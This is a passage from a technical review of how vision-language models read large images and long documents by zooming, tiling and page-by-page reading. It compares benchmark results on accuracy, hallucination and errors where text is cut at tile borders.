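Looking at the image again can also fail. *Self-Prophetic Decoding to Unlock Visual Search in LVLMs* describes a case in which a model found the correct region on its third turn, but the text there was too unclear to read and the model answered incorrectly. In such cases, a model should report that it can't read the text.

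*Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) suggests that a model should learn where to zoom before it learns whether to zoom. It also notes that most benchmark images have only one region to find. High scores on these images therefore don't show that a model can detect when it needs another region.

### Reading every tile and combining the notes

Reading every tile avoids the risk of never looking at the right one. *Visual Parallel Search* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2026) lets a main model request a grid of between 3 × 3 and 8 × 8 tiles. A separate model run reads each tile with the question and returns a note with any evidence, a possible answer, a location and a confidence level. The main model reads the notes and can zoom into one tile or a box covering several neighbouring tiles.

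Unlike the decoder of a model with built-in tiling, the main model gets only text notes about the tiles it doesn't zoom into, so it has to go back to the image to check whether a digit in a note was misread.

Adding the notes raised average accuracy over zooming alone in 14 of 15 comparisons, with most of the improvement in small models. On HR-Bench 8K, a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 69.0% to 76.1%, but a 27-billion-parameter model rose only from 88.8% to 89.3%. The small model may have been bad at choosing where to look first. The notes require up to 64 extra model runs, and Tao and colleagues did not give the zoom-only system the same amount of computation.

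The notes alone may provide most of the benefit. When the researchers made a trained 4-billion-parameter model answer from one set of notes without zooming, it got 65.5% of 200 questions right, against 67.5% when it could use both tools, a difference of four questions.

Using more tiles also creates more chances for a false report. If only one of 64 tiles contains the object and each of the other 63 has a 2% chance of producing a false report, the chance of at least one is 72% (1 − 0.98⁶³). The main model then has to reject it, and accuracy on the final question doesn't show how often it does.

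### Reading long documents page by page

*SCoPE VLM* (Lim, Koo and Madisetti, 2025) treats each page of a document as a region. The model starts on the first page. At each step it notes anything relevant, then either answers or chooses how many pages to move forward or back. The input for the next step includes the new page, the question and all the notes, but no images of earlier pages.

They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on examples of this procedure, then used reinforcement learning on the final move and the answer. They compared the trained model with the original model reading all the pages at once. Scores run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for answers close to the correct wording.

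| Test | Pages per question | All pages at once | SCoPE VLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | 1 | 92.5 | 85.4 |
| MP-DocVQA | 5.6 | 76.3 | 73.1 |
| DUDE | 5.6 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| M3DocVQA | 13.2 | 43.7 | 48.3 |
| SlideVQA | 20.0 | 51.5 | 57.3 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | 51.7 | 14.0 | 17.9 |

SCoPE VLM did better than the original model on the three tests with the longest documents. However, both had the same limit on visual tokens per step, and the original model had to divide its tokens among all the pages. On a set of 20 slides, SCoPE VLM could use up to 20 times as many tokens for each slide. All three tests also come from collections that supplied SCoPE VLM's training questions.

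When Lim and colleagues instead set the same token limit for each page, the original model, which read all the pages at once, scored higher than SCoPE VLM, with 53.4 against 45.6 on M3DocVQA and 65.0 against 59.1 on SlideVQA. SCoPE VLM looked at about half the pages and needed 13 to 14 gigabytes of graphics memory, while the original model needed 79 on M3DocVQA and 41 on SlideVQA. Page-by-page reading is therefore a good way to save memory, but when it scores higher, the gain seems to come mostly from larger print.

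To test whether the model had learned which pages to visit, the researchers replaced its chosen moves with random or serial ones. On MP-DocVQA, the version without reinforcement learning scored 74.5 with its own moves, 46.8 with random moves and 40.3 in serial order. Much of this gap could come from reading more, because the model visited 76% of the pages with its own moves and only about 22% otherwise. M3DocVQA provides better evidence that the model's choices helped, because the shares of pages visited were closer (53%, 49% and 45%). The scores there were 46.1 with its own moves, 39.2 with random moves and 41.2 in serial order.

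In another ablation, which used a shorter run of reinforcement learning, the training hardly changed the average score (48.2, against 48.0 without it) but lowered the share of pages visited from 78% to 72%. Rewarding only the last step reduced the share of unanswered questions from 8.2% to 4.7%, but the average score fell to 47.2. Lim and colleagues suspect this version answered too early or guessed. They don't report how many of the extra answers made false claims about the document, which would measure hallucination.

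### Finding evidence before answering

*End-to-End Document Understanding via Chain-of-Reading* gives the model all the pages and changes how it reasons about them. The paper trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 26,088 questions with written reasoning that plans the search, locates and collects the evidence, and then answers. For example, to find the policy with the fewest "No" responses, the model lists each percentage with its page number before comparing them. The method doesn't crop the pages, so the text stays the same size.

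The full method adds two more kinds of training. In one, called Mask-AR, the model reconstructs hidden figure captions from the figure and the rest of the document. In the other, it learns to prefer good responses to ones with typical errors. The ablation gives these accuracies:

| Training | MMLongBench-Doc (%) | LongDocURL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 39.2 |
| Evidence-first reasoning | 34.0 | 47.0 |
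| Reasoning and captions | 35.1 | 48.1 |
| Reasoning and preferences | 35.9 | 48.9 |
| All three | 37.4 | 51.5 |

Evidence-first reasoning accounts for most of the improvement, but some of the gain could come simply from training on long documents, because the table doesn't include a version trained on the same questions without the written search.

The paper's closest measure of hallucination is accuracy on questions that the document can't answer, which rose from 31.1% to 45.5% with training, still less than half. A model can score well on these questions by refusing often. Gemini 1.5 Pro got 69.2% of them right but only 21.1% of the questions with evidence on a single page. The trained model also improved on the single-page questions, from 24.3% to 41.9%, so it wasn't just refusing more.

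No published test seems to have had one model answer questions about the same rendered pages both whole and region by region, with equal letter size and an equal number of visual tokens. Lim and colleagues come fairly close with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which they didn't train for either procedure. With the same limit for each page, it scored 63.7 on M3DocVQA when it read the document at once and 41.0 when it read page by page. On SlideVQA, the scores were 75.5 and 66.7. But the model skipped 41% to 50% of the pages when it chose which ones to read, so it used fewer visual tokens and may never have reached the evidence. The regions were also whole pages, so the result doesn't show what happens when a system divides a crowded page.

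### Two other kinds of splitting for object hallucination

Some methods split an image without enlarging any part of it. *Watch Closely* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hallucination Disentangled Decoding (HDD). A segmentation model outlines the objects in a photograph. HDD then copies the largest 5% of the outlined areas into one picture and everything else into another, with the missing parts blanked out. Each object keeps its original size and position.

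For each next token, the vision-language model computes scores for the original, both partial pictures and a completely blank image. HDD selects the partial picture whose predictions differ more from those for the blank image. The adjusted score for a word is

score = (1 + α) [(1 − δ) s_original + δ s_part] − α s_blank

Here δ is how much more one partial picture's predictions differ from the blank image's than the other's do, and α controls how strongly HDD subtracts the language prior. For example, when α is 0.5 and δ is 0.4, "handbag" gets an adjusted score of 1.65 if it scores 2.0 on the original, 1.0 on the selected part and 1.5 on the blank image. "Golf cart" gets 3.12 if it scores 1.8, 2.5 and 0 on the same images. The adjustment reverses the model's slight preference for "handbag", much of which didn't depend on the photograph.

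HDD reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. The share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 20.8% to 18.4% (from 104 to 92 of 500), while their average length fell only from 54.5 to 52.7. InstructBLIP's share fell from 25.8% to 21.2%.

HDD raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 81.1% to 83.3% on the hardest questions in POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is in a photograph. But the split probably does little to prevent false yes answers. Nearly half of the δ values were close to zero, which the researchers attribute to questions about absent objects, since neither partial picture contains the object. When δ is zero, the partial picture drops out of the formula, leaving only the blank-image subtraction.

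A September 2026 method called CORAL splits an image in a different sense. Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, make two copies of the whole image, adding random noise to one and subtracting the same noise from the other. For each object word, they measure how far its score drops in each copy, d₁ and d₂, and compute

M = |d₁ + d₂| − |d₁ − d₂|

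If the image really supports the word, both kinds of noise should lower its score. Drops of 2.0 and 1.5 give M = 3.0. If the word has no visual support, the changes should be mostly random, and changes of 1.0 and −1.0 give M = −2.0. Unsupported words should then have positive and negative values about equally often, so the negative values give an estimate of how many unsupported words are among the positive ones:

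estimated false discovery rate = number with M ≤ −s / number with M ≥ s

CORAL uses the lowest cutoff s that keeps this estimate at or below 10%, and rejects words below it. If 20 words have M of at least s and two have M of −s or less, the estimate is 2/20, or 10%. The calculation assumes that random changes are symmetrical, which according to the paper is only approximately true for these models.

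On the hardest POPE questions, CORAL reduced the average share of accepted objects that weren't in the image from 9.7% to 7.6% across three models. The models were already under the 10% target without CORAL, so meeting it is weak evidence that the cutoff works. Recall, the share of real objects that the models recognised, rose much more, from 52.8% to 86.5%. That is surprising because CORAL's main step rejects words, and the ablation doesn't explain it. The paper reports that removing the cutoff increases recall, but its table shows recall falling from 94.9% to 92.4%.

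HDD removes objects from view, and CORAL varies the noise over an image but keeps it whole. Crops can give the model more pixels per letter, shorter outputs and less text to search, but neither of these methods does any of this. For example, a blurred 8 on an invoice would be no larger in any of the copies they make. The results for both methods also come from photographs and from older or fairly small models.

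## Text and objects cut at region borders

A vertical tile border through the number 1,250 can leave "1," in the left tile and "250" in the right one. If the model drops the fragment at the edge of the left tile, it writes 250. If it takes "1," as the start of a number and fills in likely digits, it may write 1,000. If it reads both fragments without joining them, it reports two numbers, 1 and 250. These all look like ordinary numbers, so a reader has no reason to suspect an error.

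A model can make the same kinds of mistakes with cut words and cut objects. *FALCON* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pineapple", which a border can divide into "pine" and "apple", both ordinary words. A model could miss a teddy bear cut in half, mistake it for something else or count it as two bears.

When the model itself tiles the image, the decoder receives both halves of the number and could still join them, but they are far apart in the sequence. InternVL3.5 represents each tile with 16 rows of 16 visual tokens. If the tokens run row by row through one tile and then the next, two tokens that touch across the border are 241 places apart, whereas in an undivided image they would be next to each other. When a system transcribes each region separately, no decoder receives both halves, and the software that joins the transcripts has only "1," and "250".

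Cuts miss most words. The 896-pixel page from the earlier examples has roughly 60 lines and 1,500 words, so one vertical cut would pass through about 50 words, or 3%. A horizontal cut may miss the text or run through a line, leaving the tops of the letters in one tile and the bottoms in another.

### Measuring the loss at tile borders

*HiRes-LLaVA* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) measures this damage with a test called EntityGrid-QA. Each image is blank except for one or two items, such as the word "apple", the number 0.596, a teddy bear or a triangle. The image is twice as wide and twice as tall as a tile, so the model cuts it into four tiles. Items appear at nine positions in a three-by-three grid. The four corner positions each lie inside a tile, and the other five lie on a cut. Multiple-choice questions ask what an item is, where it is relative to another, or how many there are.

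| Model | Inside a tile (%) | On a border (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 66.2 | 58.2 | 8.0 |
| Monkey | 63.2 | 57.4 | 5.8 |
| XComposer | 68.0 | 59.2 | 8.8 |
| HiRes-LLaVA, with a repair | 66.5 | 62.0 | 4.5 |

The three older models lost about 6 to 9 points at the borders. In a separate example, a border split the number 1.14, and Monkey read it as 1.4.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their images are simple. A bigger problem is that every model in the comparison uses tiles, so the table can't show whether the border positions would be harder even without cuts. *LLaVA-UHD v3* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to suspect they would be. The team trained one version of a model on tiles and another on whole images, then asked each for the direction of an object from a star in the centre. Although each object fitted inside one tile, the tiled version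 did worse when the object was directly above, below, left or right of the star than when it was in a corner. The whole-image version did about equally well everywhere. Four of the five border positions in EntityGrid-QA are in those directions, so part of the loss may come from comparing positions across tiles.

A much larger failure appeared in the tiled version of *VectraYX-Vision-1B*, the small cybersecurity model that never read an address correctly. On a test of whether the model reports that something isn't in the image, its hallucination rate rose from 18–26% to 86%, and it made up file paths and function names. The developers warn against treating this as the effect of tiling in general. Their model had no thumbnail, and its encoder reused the same position codes in all four tiles, so the model had little information about which tile was which.

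### Letting the tiles exchange information

HiRes-LLaVA's repair, the SliceRestore adapter, works inside four late layers of the image encoder. In each of them:

1. The encoder processes every tile separately, as usual.
2. The adapter puts the vectors from all the tiles back in their original places, forming a map of the whole image.
3. One branch mixes each vector with its immediate neighbours, including those across a border. Another branch shrinks the map, lets all its parts exchange information through attention, and enlarges it again.
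4. The adapter adds the two results together, cuts the map back into tiles, and adds each piece to that tile's own vectors.

The vectors for "1," can then carry information about "250" before the decoder receives either.

The evidence for the adapter is weak. It raised the average score on four tests of questions about documents and text in images from 52.9 to 53.6. Adding learned markers to separate the tiles, a simpler change, then raised the average to 55.4. The models in the EntityGrid-QA table also differ in their training, so the adapter may not be the only reason for HiRes-LLaVA's smaller loss.

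FALCON passes information between tiles through registers, which are extra vectors that summarise a tile:

1. The system cuts the image into at most 16 tiles and adds 64 registers to the 576 patches of each one.
2. In every encoder layer, attention within a tile lets its registers collect information from its patches.
3. The registers from all the tiles then exchange information in a second attention step.
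4. They return to their tiles, where the patches can draw on them in the next layer.
5. After the last layer, the decoder receives only the registers.

The exchange takes little compute because there are few registers. Sixteen tiles have 1,024 registers in total, which make about 1 million pairs to compare. Comparing all 9,216 patches with one another would involve about 85 million pairs.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with two other repairs. One cuts the image a second time in different places, and the other lets patches exchange information within small windows that straddle the borders. Besides V* and POPE, they used MME-RealWorld, which covers several kinds of large image.

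| Repair | V* | MME-RealWorld, perception | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Second set of cuts | 50.3 | 38.4 | 86.3 |
| Windows across borders | 60.2 | 41.0 | 86.4 |
| Registers | 61.3 | 42.1 | 87.3 |

Exchanging information helped far more than cutting the image again, and most of the gain on V* came from the small windows. The higher POPE score could mean fewer invented objects or fewer missed ones. The tests also don't separate objects on borders from other objects, so it's unclear whether rejoining cut objects caused the improvement.

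### From repaired tiles to whole images

Sun and colleagues write that modules like these are little used in commercial models, and that recent models tend to encode the whole image instead. In their comparison, whole-image encoding scored 73.6% on questions about the positions, sizes and number of simple shapes, while tiling scored 62.6%. On general tests, the scores were 69.6% and 67.5%. But the tiled version had less training, because its first stage used only thumbnails.

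Fang, Qin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *LLaVA-UHD v4*, a later paper from the same line of work. They compared whole-image encoding with tiles plus a thumbnail, using the same training data and the same budget of visual tokens for the decoder. In the four main comparisons, tiles with a thumbnail beat whole-image encoding by 0.5 to 1.7 points on average. The advantage was 3.6 to 5.5 points on OCRBench, a test of reading text, and 0.6 to 7.0 points on HallusionBench. They suggest that separate tiles make the encoder concentrate on local detail.

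Magnification is another possible explanation. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano V2 VL* (2025) also reports that whole-image encoding did worse than tiling on OCRBench, but notes that its tiling procedure sometimes greatly enlarged small images. If Fang and colleagues' procedure did the same, larger letters could account for some of their gain.

The findings are easier to reconcile if tiles help models read fine print but make it harder for them to judge positions across the image. Fang and colleagues concede that tiles break up context at their borders, and they rely on the thumbnail to connect it. The extra detail can still outweigh this damage. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) found that sending large photographs as tiles raised the accuracy of four recent models by 11 to 14.5 points.

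Even a whole-image encoder starts by cutting the image into patches. *Grid2Matrix* (2026), which tests how well models read the cells of a grid, found that accuracy fell as cells crossed more patch boundaries. Attention between patches therefore doesn't fully undo the effect of a cut.

### Overlapping tiles and duplicate readings

A simpler fix is to overlap neighbouring tiles. If they share a strip 128 pixels wide, any object up to 128 pixels across appears whole in at least one tile.

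Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2026), in *From Full Boards to Tiny Defects*, directly measured how much this helps when searching photographs of circuit boards for defects such as short circuits. They used YOLO12n, which is an object detector, not a language model, so the results show how cuts affect finding an object but not how a decoder would fill in a missing part.

The researchers cut two collections of images into tiles of 640 by 640 pixels, with and without a 128-pixel overlap. They measured how recall varied with the distance from each defect's centre to the nearest tile edge.

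| Distance from tile edge | First set, no overlap (%) | First set, overlap (%) | Second set, no overlap (%) | Second set, overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 pixels | 26.1 | 69.6 | 62.9 | 100.0 |
| 16–32 pixels | 54.2 | 54.2 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| More than 32 pixels | 83.2 | 81.8 | 98.7 | 96.9 |

Within 16 pixels of an edge, the detector found many more defects with overlap than without it, though the samples were small. Overlap raised the count from 6 to 16 of the 23 defects in the first set, and from 22 to all 35 in the second. Without overlap, recall in this zone was lower on tiles than on the whole photograph reduced to 1,280 pixels, where it was 65.2% for the first set and 74.3% for the second.

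The scoring may overstate how many defects the detector failed to find. A box counts as correct only if the area it shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two cover together. When a cut divides a defect down the middle, a perfect box around either half barely reaches that threshold. Some defects counted as missed may therefore have had a box around one part.

Overlap required about 35% more tiles and produced more false detections. In the first set, the detector found seven more real defects with overlap, but judging by the reported precision, false detections rose from about 96 to 119.

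Overlap also means the detector can find the same defect twice. The usual remedy, non-maximum suppression, compares boxes of the same type that overlap strongly, keeps the one with the highest confidence, and deletes the rest. This removes the duplicate when both tiles show the whole defect, but if each tile shows a different half, the two boxes barely overlap and both remain.

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues therefore adjust the confidence of boxes near a border before removing duplicates:

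s′ = min(1, s + 0.2A)

Here s is the original confidence, and A is the confidence of a matching box across the border, or zero if there is no match. A box's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.62 if its match has a confidence of 0.6. This adjustment added almost nothing to the overlap and left overall recall unchanged in both sets.

Merging overlapping transcripts is harder if the text has no coordinates, because the software has to match the words at the end of one transcript with those at the start of the next. If it misses a match, a charge of 1,250 appears twice and any total is 1,250 too high. If it matches too loosely, it can merge two separate charges for the same amount. One tile may also show the whole number and its neighbour only "250", and a simple matching program could keep both. If the two readings are 1,250 and 1,260, the software has to choose one, but the disagreement is a useful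 warning to check the page.

### When the layout box is wrong

Crops that follow the layout avoid these cuts only if the boxes are accurate, and an error too small to matter in a layout test can remove a line of text. MinerU2.5 finds the blocks of a page on a thumbnail. For an A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch, each thumbnail pixel covers 3.4 scan pixels vertically, and lines of 10-point type with normal spacing are about 50 scan pixels apart. A box that stops 15 thumbnail pixels above the bottom of a paragraph therefore loses a whole line. If the paragraph is 560 scan pixels high, the box still covers 91% of it, so a test that requires 50% overlap would count the box as correct.

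On the invoice, the lost line could be the total. A smaller error might leave only the tops of its digits, and the decoder would have to guess the number from those. If the detector misses the table altogether, the transcript has no goods or prices, but the rest of the page may still read normally.

*Youtu-Parsing* (2026) describes a system that keeps the boxes but doesn't crop the page. An encoder processes the full page once and stores the resulting vectors. The language model uses them to list the position and type of each block. It then receives each block's coordinates as a prompt and transcribes the block from the same vectors. If a box is slightly too short, the model still has access to information about the missing line. But if the model never lists a block, it gets no prompt to transcribe it, so the block is lost.

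On OmniDocBench, the system scored 93.2 overall, against 92.6 for PaddleOCR-VL, which crops. But PaddleOCR-VL made fewer errors in ordinary text, with an edit distance of 0.035 against 0.045. The two systems differ in size and training, so these scores don't show whether avoiding crops helps. In the more controlled experiment in *Dolphin*, crops worked better than coordinates, though the model received the full page at a much lower resolution.

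*Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) uses the boxes only as hints. A detector finds the blocks, and software adds their types and coordinates to the prompt of a small vision-language model. The model also receives the full page and transcribes it in one output, so it can still read a block that the detector missed.

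On 10,000 pages with unfamiliar layouts, the hints and accompanying training raised the transcripts' F1 score from 0.37 to 0.92. Nearly all of the gain came from recovering missing text, as recall rose from 0.26 to 0.90 while precision rose only from 0.94 to 0.95. The original model had invented little text on these pages, so there was little to remove. On a separate collection of 26,000 pages, the average share of outputs that fell into endless loops dropped from 3.9% to 2.4%.

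To simulate missed boxes, El Hachem and colleagues removed some of the boxes they gave the model as hints, using a dropout rate of 30%. F1 was 0.856, compared with 0.854 when they kept all the boxes. It is unclear whether the 30% refers to the boxes or to the pages from which they removed boxes. More importantly, they ran this test on familiar kinds of pages, where the original model scored 0.84 without any hints, so removing every box might have made little difference. Removing boxes from the unfamiliar pages would be a better test, because the hints improved the score much more there.

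### What the repairs cost

Overlap needs no changes to the model, but the system has to process the repeated strips and then remove the duplicates. Full-page encoding avoids both tasks but requires more computation. In Sun and colleagues' tests of one whole-image encoder, quadrupling the pixels from 512 by 512 to 1,024 by 1,024 raised the time before the first word of an answer nearly fivefold, from 61 to 296 milliseconds. Their own encoder merges patches as it works, which cut the time for the larger image to 121 milliseconds with similar accuracy.

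Youtu-Parsing accepts images of up to 12,288 squares, each 32 by 32 pixels. A full A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch fills about 8,600 of them. If each square becomes one visual token, the scan takes more than twice as many tokens as the average of 3,256 that Cui and colleagues report for MinerU2.5, which crops the page.

El Hachem and colleagues' hints add a median of only 74 tokens to the prompt and 15% to the processing time of a model that already reads the full page. But the model still writes one long transcript, so this method lacks any benefit of shorter outputs.

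Users of a commercial model can't add registers or an adapter to its encoder, so their practical options are to overlap the pieces, send the full page along with them, or move a cut to blank space between columns or lines.

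## Questions whose evidence is spread over several regions

Moving every cut to blank space keeps words and objects whole, but it can still separate a number from the text that explains it. Suppose that a system transcribes every region of a report without one wrong character, then answers each question from a single region. It can still make mistakes like these:

| What the region shows | What is in another region | Wrong answer |
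|---|---|---|
| A cell with the number 1,250 | The column header, "Sales (£ thousands)" | Sales were £1,250. |
| "Safe for daily use*" | The footnote, "*Except for children under 12" | An eight-year-old can use it daily. |
| A chart with a rising blue line | The legend, in which blue means imports | Exports rose. |
| Expenses of £400 and £300 | A third block, with £200 | Expenses came to £700. |
| A table of 30 employees | The last 12 rows, on the next page | The firm has 30 employees. |

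The last answer is a hallucination even though the model didn't misread anything. The region lists 30 employees, but the user asked about the whole document, which lists 42.

In *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the pages and regions containing the evidence for each question about a long document and wrote out the necessary facts. Models given all of this had something close to a perfect reading of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered 92.0% of the questions correctly, and the much smaller Ministral3-8B answered 78.6%. Most of the remaining errors must come from connecting or interpreting the facts. A few may be grading mistakes, since the model that graded the answers disagreed with people about 3% of the time.

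### How often a split separates the evidence

Suppose that an answer needs k facts, and that each fact is equally likely to fall in any of n equal regions, wherever the others are. The first fact can fall anywhere. Each of the other k − 1 facts then has a 1/n chance of landing in the same region, so

P(all facts in one region) = (1/n)^(k−1) = n^(1−k)

If an image is split into four tiles and two facts are placed in it at random, the chance that both are in the same tile is 1/4. The chance falls to 1/16 if there are 16 tiles, or if there are four tiles and three facts that must all be in the same one.

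On real pages, an amount is usually next to its label, so the two share a tile more often than the formula predicts for randomly placed facts. But the column header and bottom row of a full-page table are at opposite ends of the page, so a grid with two rows of tiles always separates them. Crops that follow the layout keep a table together but can still separate it from a footnote or a second table.

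The risk of a false report, 72% in the earlier example with 64 tiles, is already substantial with fewer regions. If each of 16 irrelevant regions produces a false detection 2% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

The errors may not be independent, because the same logo on every page could cause the same false detection each time. If all 16 regions always failed together, the chance of any false detection would be only 2%, but each failure would produce 16 of them. The expected number of false detections is 0.32 whether or not the errors are independent.

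### Absence, counting and comparison

A system can confirm that a contract mentions a penalty by finding one mention, but to report correctly that there is none, it has to read every region without a false detection. With the independent errors above, a system that accepts any single report would wrongly find a penalty 28% of the time. Requiring two reports would cut this to 4%, but the system would then miss a penalty that the contract mentions only once.

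Each false detection raises a system's count by one, and each missed item lowers it by one. The system may also count an item twice if it appears in two overlapping regions. These errors can cancel out, so a correct count doesn't prove that the system found the right items.

A comparison requires a complete set of values in the same units, and one misread value can determine the result. If a model misreads one of 16 invoices as £950 instead of £450, the average changes by only about £31. But if the question is which invoice is largest, the model may well pick the misread one.

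*VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on human-written questions about real PDFs. When given three retrieved pages, the models scored 24.6 points lower on table questions that required a comparison than on those that asked for a description. The gap was similar when the models received exactly the right pages, so finding the evidence isn't the only difficulty. Much of the difficulty is in reading the tables, because adding correct transcripts of them to the right pages raised one model's accuracy on comparison questions by 17.4 points.

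A model that sees only one region may also fill in missing context with what is typical. If a crop shows two columns of sales figures without their years, the model may assume that the left column is the latest year, as in many financial reports. *VisionTrap* (2025) tested models on unanswerable questions about images and found that they often answered with the most plausible interpretation when they should have abstained.

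Exam papers are another example. A prompt in *TestHallVQA* (2026) asks a model to answer "question 3(b)ii", but the 3, the (b) and the ii can be on different pages. A model that sees only the page with the ii could easily answer part ii of the wrong question.

### Separated evidence and missing evidence

Removing evidence lowers accuracy much more than separating it. In *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026), Qwen3-VL-8B correctly answered 39.2% of questions that need several pages when it had all of those pages. Its accuracy fell to 18.5% without the page that a search program ranked least relevant, and to 15.9% without the page ranked most relevant. A system that answers from one region at a time also lacks evidence it needs whenever some of that evidence is in another region.

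In *DocSEAM*, Nguyen and Loy (2026) tested the effect of moving the cuts while still giving the model all of the content. They split every page of two collections into a top and a bottom half. In one version they cut through blank space near the middle, and in the other they cut between the rows of a table or the lines of a paragraph. Both versions had the same number of images and the same resolution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with and without DocSEAM, their method for passing information between neighbouring pages.

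| Model | Test | Whole pages | Cut at blank space | Cut through tables or paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | MMLongBench-Doc | 57.1 | 53.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LongDocURL | 54.5 | 50.7 | 48.4 |
| With DocSEAM | MMLongBench-Doc | 58.3 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| With DocSEAM | LongDocURL | 62.9 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

Cutting the pages at all lowered the original model's scores by 3.3 and 3.8 points, and cutting through tables and paragraphs lowered them by another 1.3 and 2.3 points. Even a cut through blank space can separate a heading or a footnote from its text. But such separations may not explain all of the loss. The split doubled the number of pages without changing the questions, so any question that refers to a page by number would also have become harder.

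The experiment didn't enlarge the halves, so it isolates the effect of cutting. When splitting does enlarge the text, the gain could offset a loss of this size.

The distance between pieces of evidence also matters, but researchers disagree about which kind of distance. On LongDocURL, Qwen3.5-9B answered 57.5% correctly when the evidence was on one page, 58.0% when it was on two adjacent pages, and 48.8% when none of the evidence pages were adjacent. Feng and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the gaps between evidence pages widened and as the evidence formed more clusters. The number of evidence pages predicted accuracy less consistently.

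By contrast, *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) reports that difference in meaning between the pages predicted difficulty better than the number of pages between them. Accuracy was also higher when the evidence came from different documents (75.7%) than from the same document (61.2%). These comparisons use different questions for each distance, so the questions with distant evidence may be harder for other reasons. Moving the same evidence closer together or further apart would be a better test.

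Larger models don't close the gap between questions that need one piece of evidence and those that need several. In *Locating Failure*, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL correctly answered 51.0% of single-evidence questions and 29.0% of multi-evidence questions, and the 32-billion-parameter version correctly answered 74.4% and 49.9%. But some gap would exist even if the models combined evidence perfectly. If a question needs two pieces of evidence, and a model gets each right independently at its single-evidence rate, it should answer 26% correctly at the smaller size (0.510²) and 55% at the larger (0.744²). The small model did slightly better than this and the large one slightly worse. Having more pieces to get right could therefore explain most of the gap, although some questions need more than two.

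Giving the model more pages only partly solves the problem, because irrelevant pages can lower accuracy. Adding 18 irrelevant pages to a complete set of evidence reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 54.4% to 43.2%, with the largest drop after the first three.

### Finding all the pages, or reading them in batches

A retrieval system can leave out irrelevant pages, but it has to find all the evidence. In VELD-QA, one system placed 85.2% of evidence pages in its top three results for questions with one evidence page, but only 70.0% for questions with several. *DocHop-QA* (2025) counts a search as successful only if it finds every piece of evidence. By this stricter measure, one retriever succeeded 39% of the time with its top five results, although individual pieces were much easier to find.

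The alternative is for the model to read everything in parts. For documents longer than eight pages, Sourati and colleagues had each model read the pages in batches, then write an answer from its intermediate findings. They compared this with giving the model only the evidence pages or the top three search results. Scores are percentages, with half credit for partly correct answers.

| Model | Evidence pages only | Three retrieved pages | All pages, in batches |
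|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.7 | 74.9 | 79.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 80.2 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.0 | 71.3 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.0 | 59.4 | 56.0 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 73.9 | 66.4 | 53.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.1 | 37.1 | 28.2 |

Reading in batches worked well for the newest large models and badly for the smaller ones. MUSE Glimmer, an open model from Meta, nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro when given only the evidence pages, but its score fell 20.7 points when it read every page.

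We can't attribute the whole loss to combining the batches. The chart questions are about single-page documents, so a model gets the same page in every setting. But GPT-5.4, which Sourati and colleagues tested separately, still scored about 5 points lower on charts in the all-pages setting than in the evidence-only setting. A difference in the instructions or the processing probably explains that drop. Most of the questions about tables and complex layouts also need only one page, so these results measure how well models find evidence more than how well they combine it.

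Experiments with long texts suggest when splitting should work. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates three sources of error: links between the pieces, mistakes that grow with the length of the input, and mistakes in combining the partial answers. Splitting matched or beat the best single reading on every task except one that required inferences about a character. In that task, the pieces depended on each other so much that the combining model would have needed nearly the whole text again.

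### Putting the pieces back in order

The simplest fix is to join the transcripts in the right order, but this can also change their meaning. For example, if an insurance policy lists losses under the heading "Not covered" and the system puts that list under the previous heading, "Covered", the combined transcript will list the excluded losses as covered.

*FinixDoc* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much reading-order accuracy depends on the kind of document. PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, a newer version of Baidu's cropping system, had a reading-order edit distance of 0.042 on OmniDocBench but 0.183 on 500 pages of financial reports and insurance clauses. MinerU2.5, which also crops, went from 0.044 to only 0.078, so cropping doesn't have to cause such a large increase. Qwen3-VL-235B, which reads whole pages, also did worse on the financial pages (0.134, against 0.068 on OmniDocBench).

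Tables that continue on the next page need a further step to join their parts. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) describes rules for checking whether the last table on one page and the first table on the next have matching column counts and structure. *MinerU-Popo* (2026) gives a model both captions, the last few rows of the first table and the first few rows of the second. The model decides whether the tables belong together and, for each column, whether the cells on either side of the break are separate entries or parts of the same entry.

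Nguyen and Loy report results on MPDocBench-Parse, a test that measures this kind of joining directly:

| System | Joined paragraphs (edit distance, lower is better) | Joined tables (score, higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, with joining rules | 0.147 | 83.1 |
| MinerU2.5, with joining rules | 0.328 | 88.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.187 | 61.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.232 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | 0.341 | 55.8 |
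| The same model with DocSEAM | 0.172 | 62.9 |

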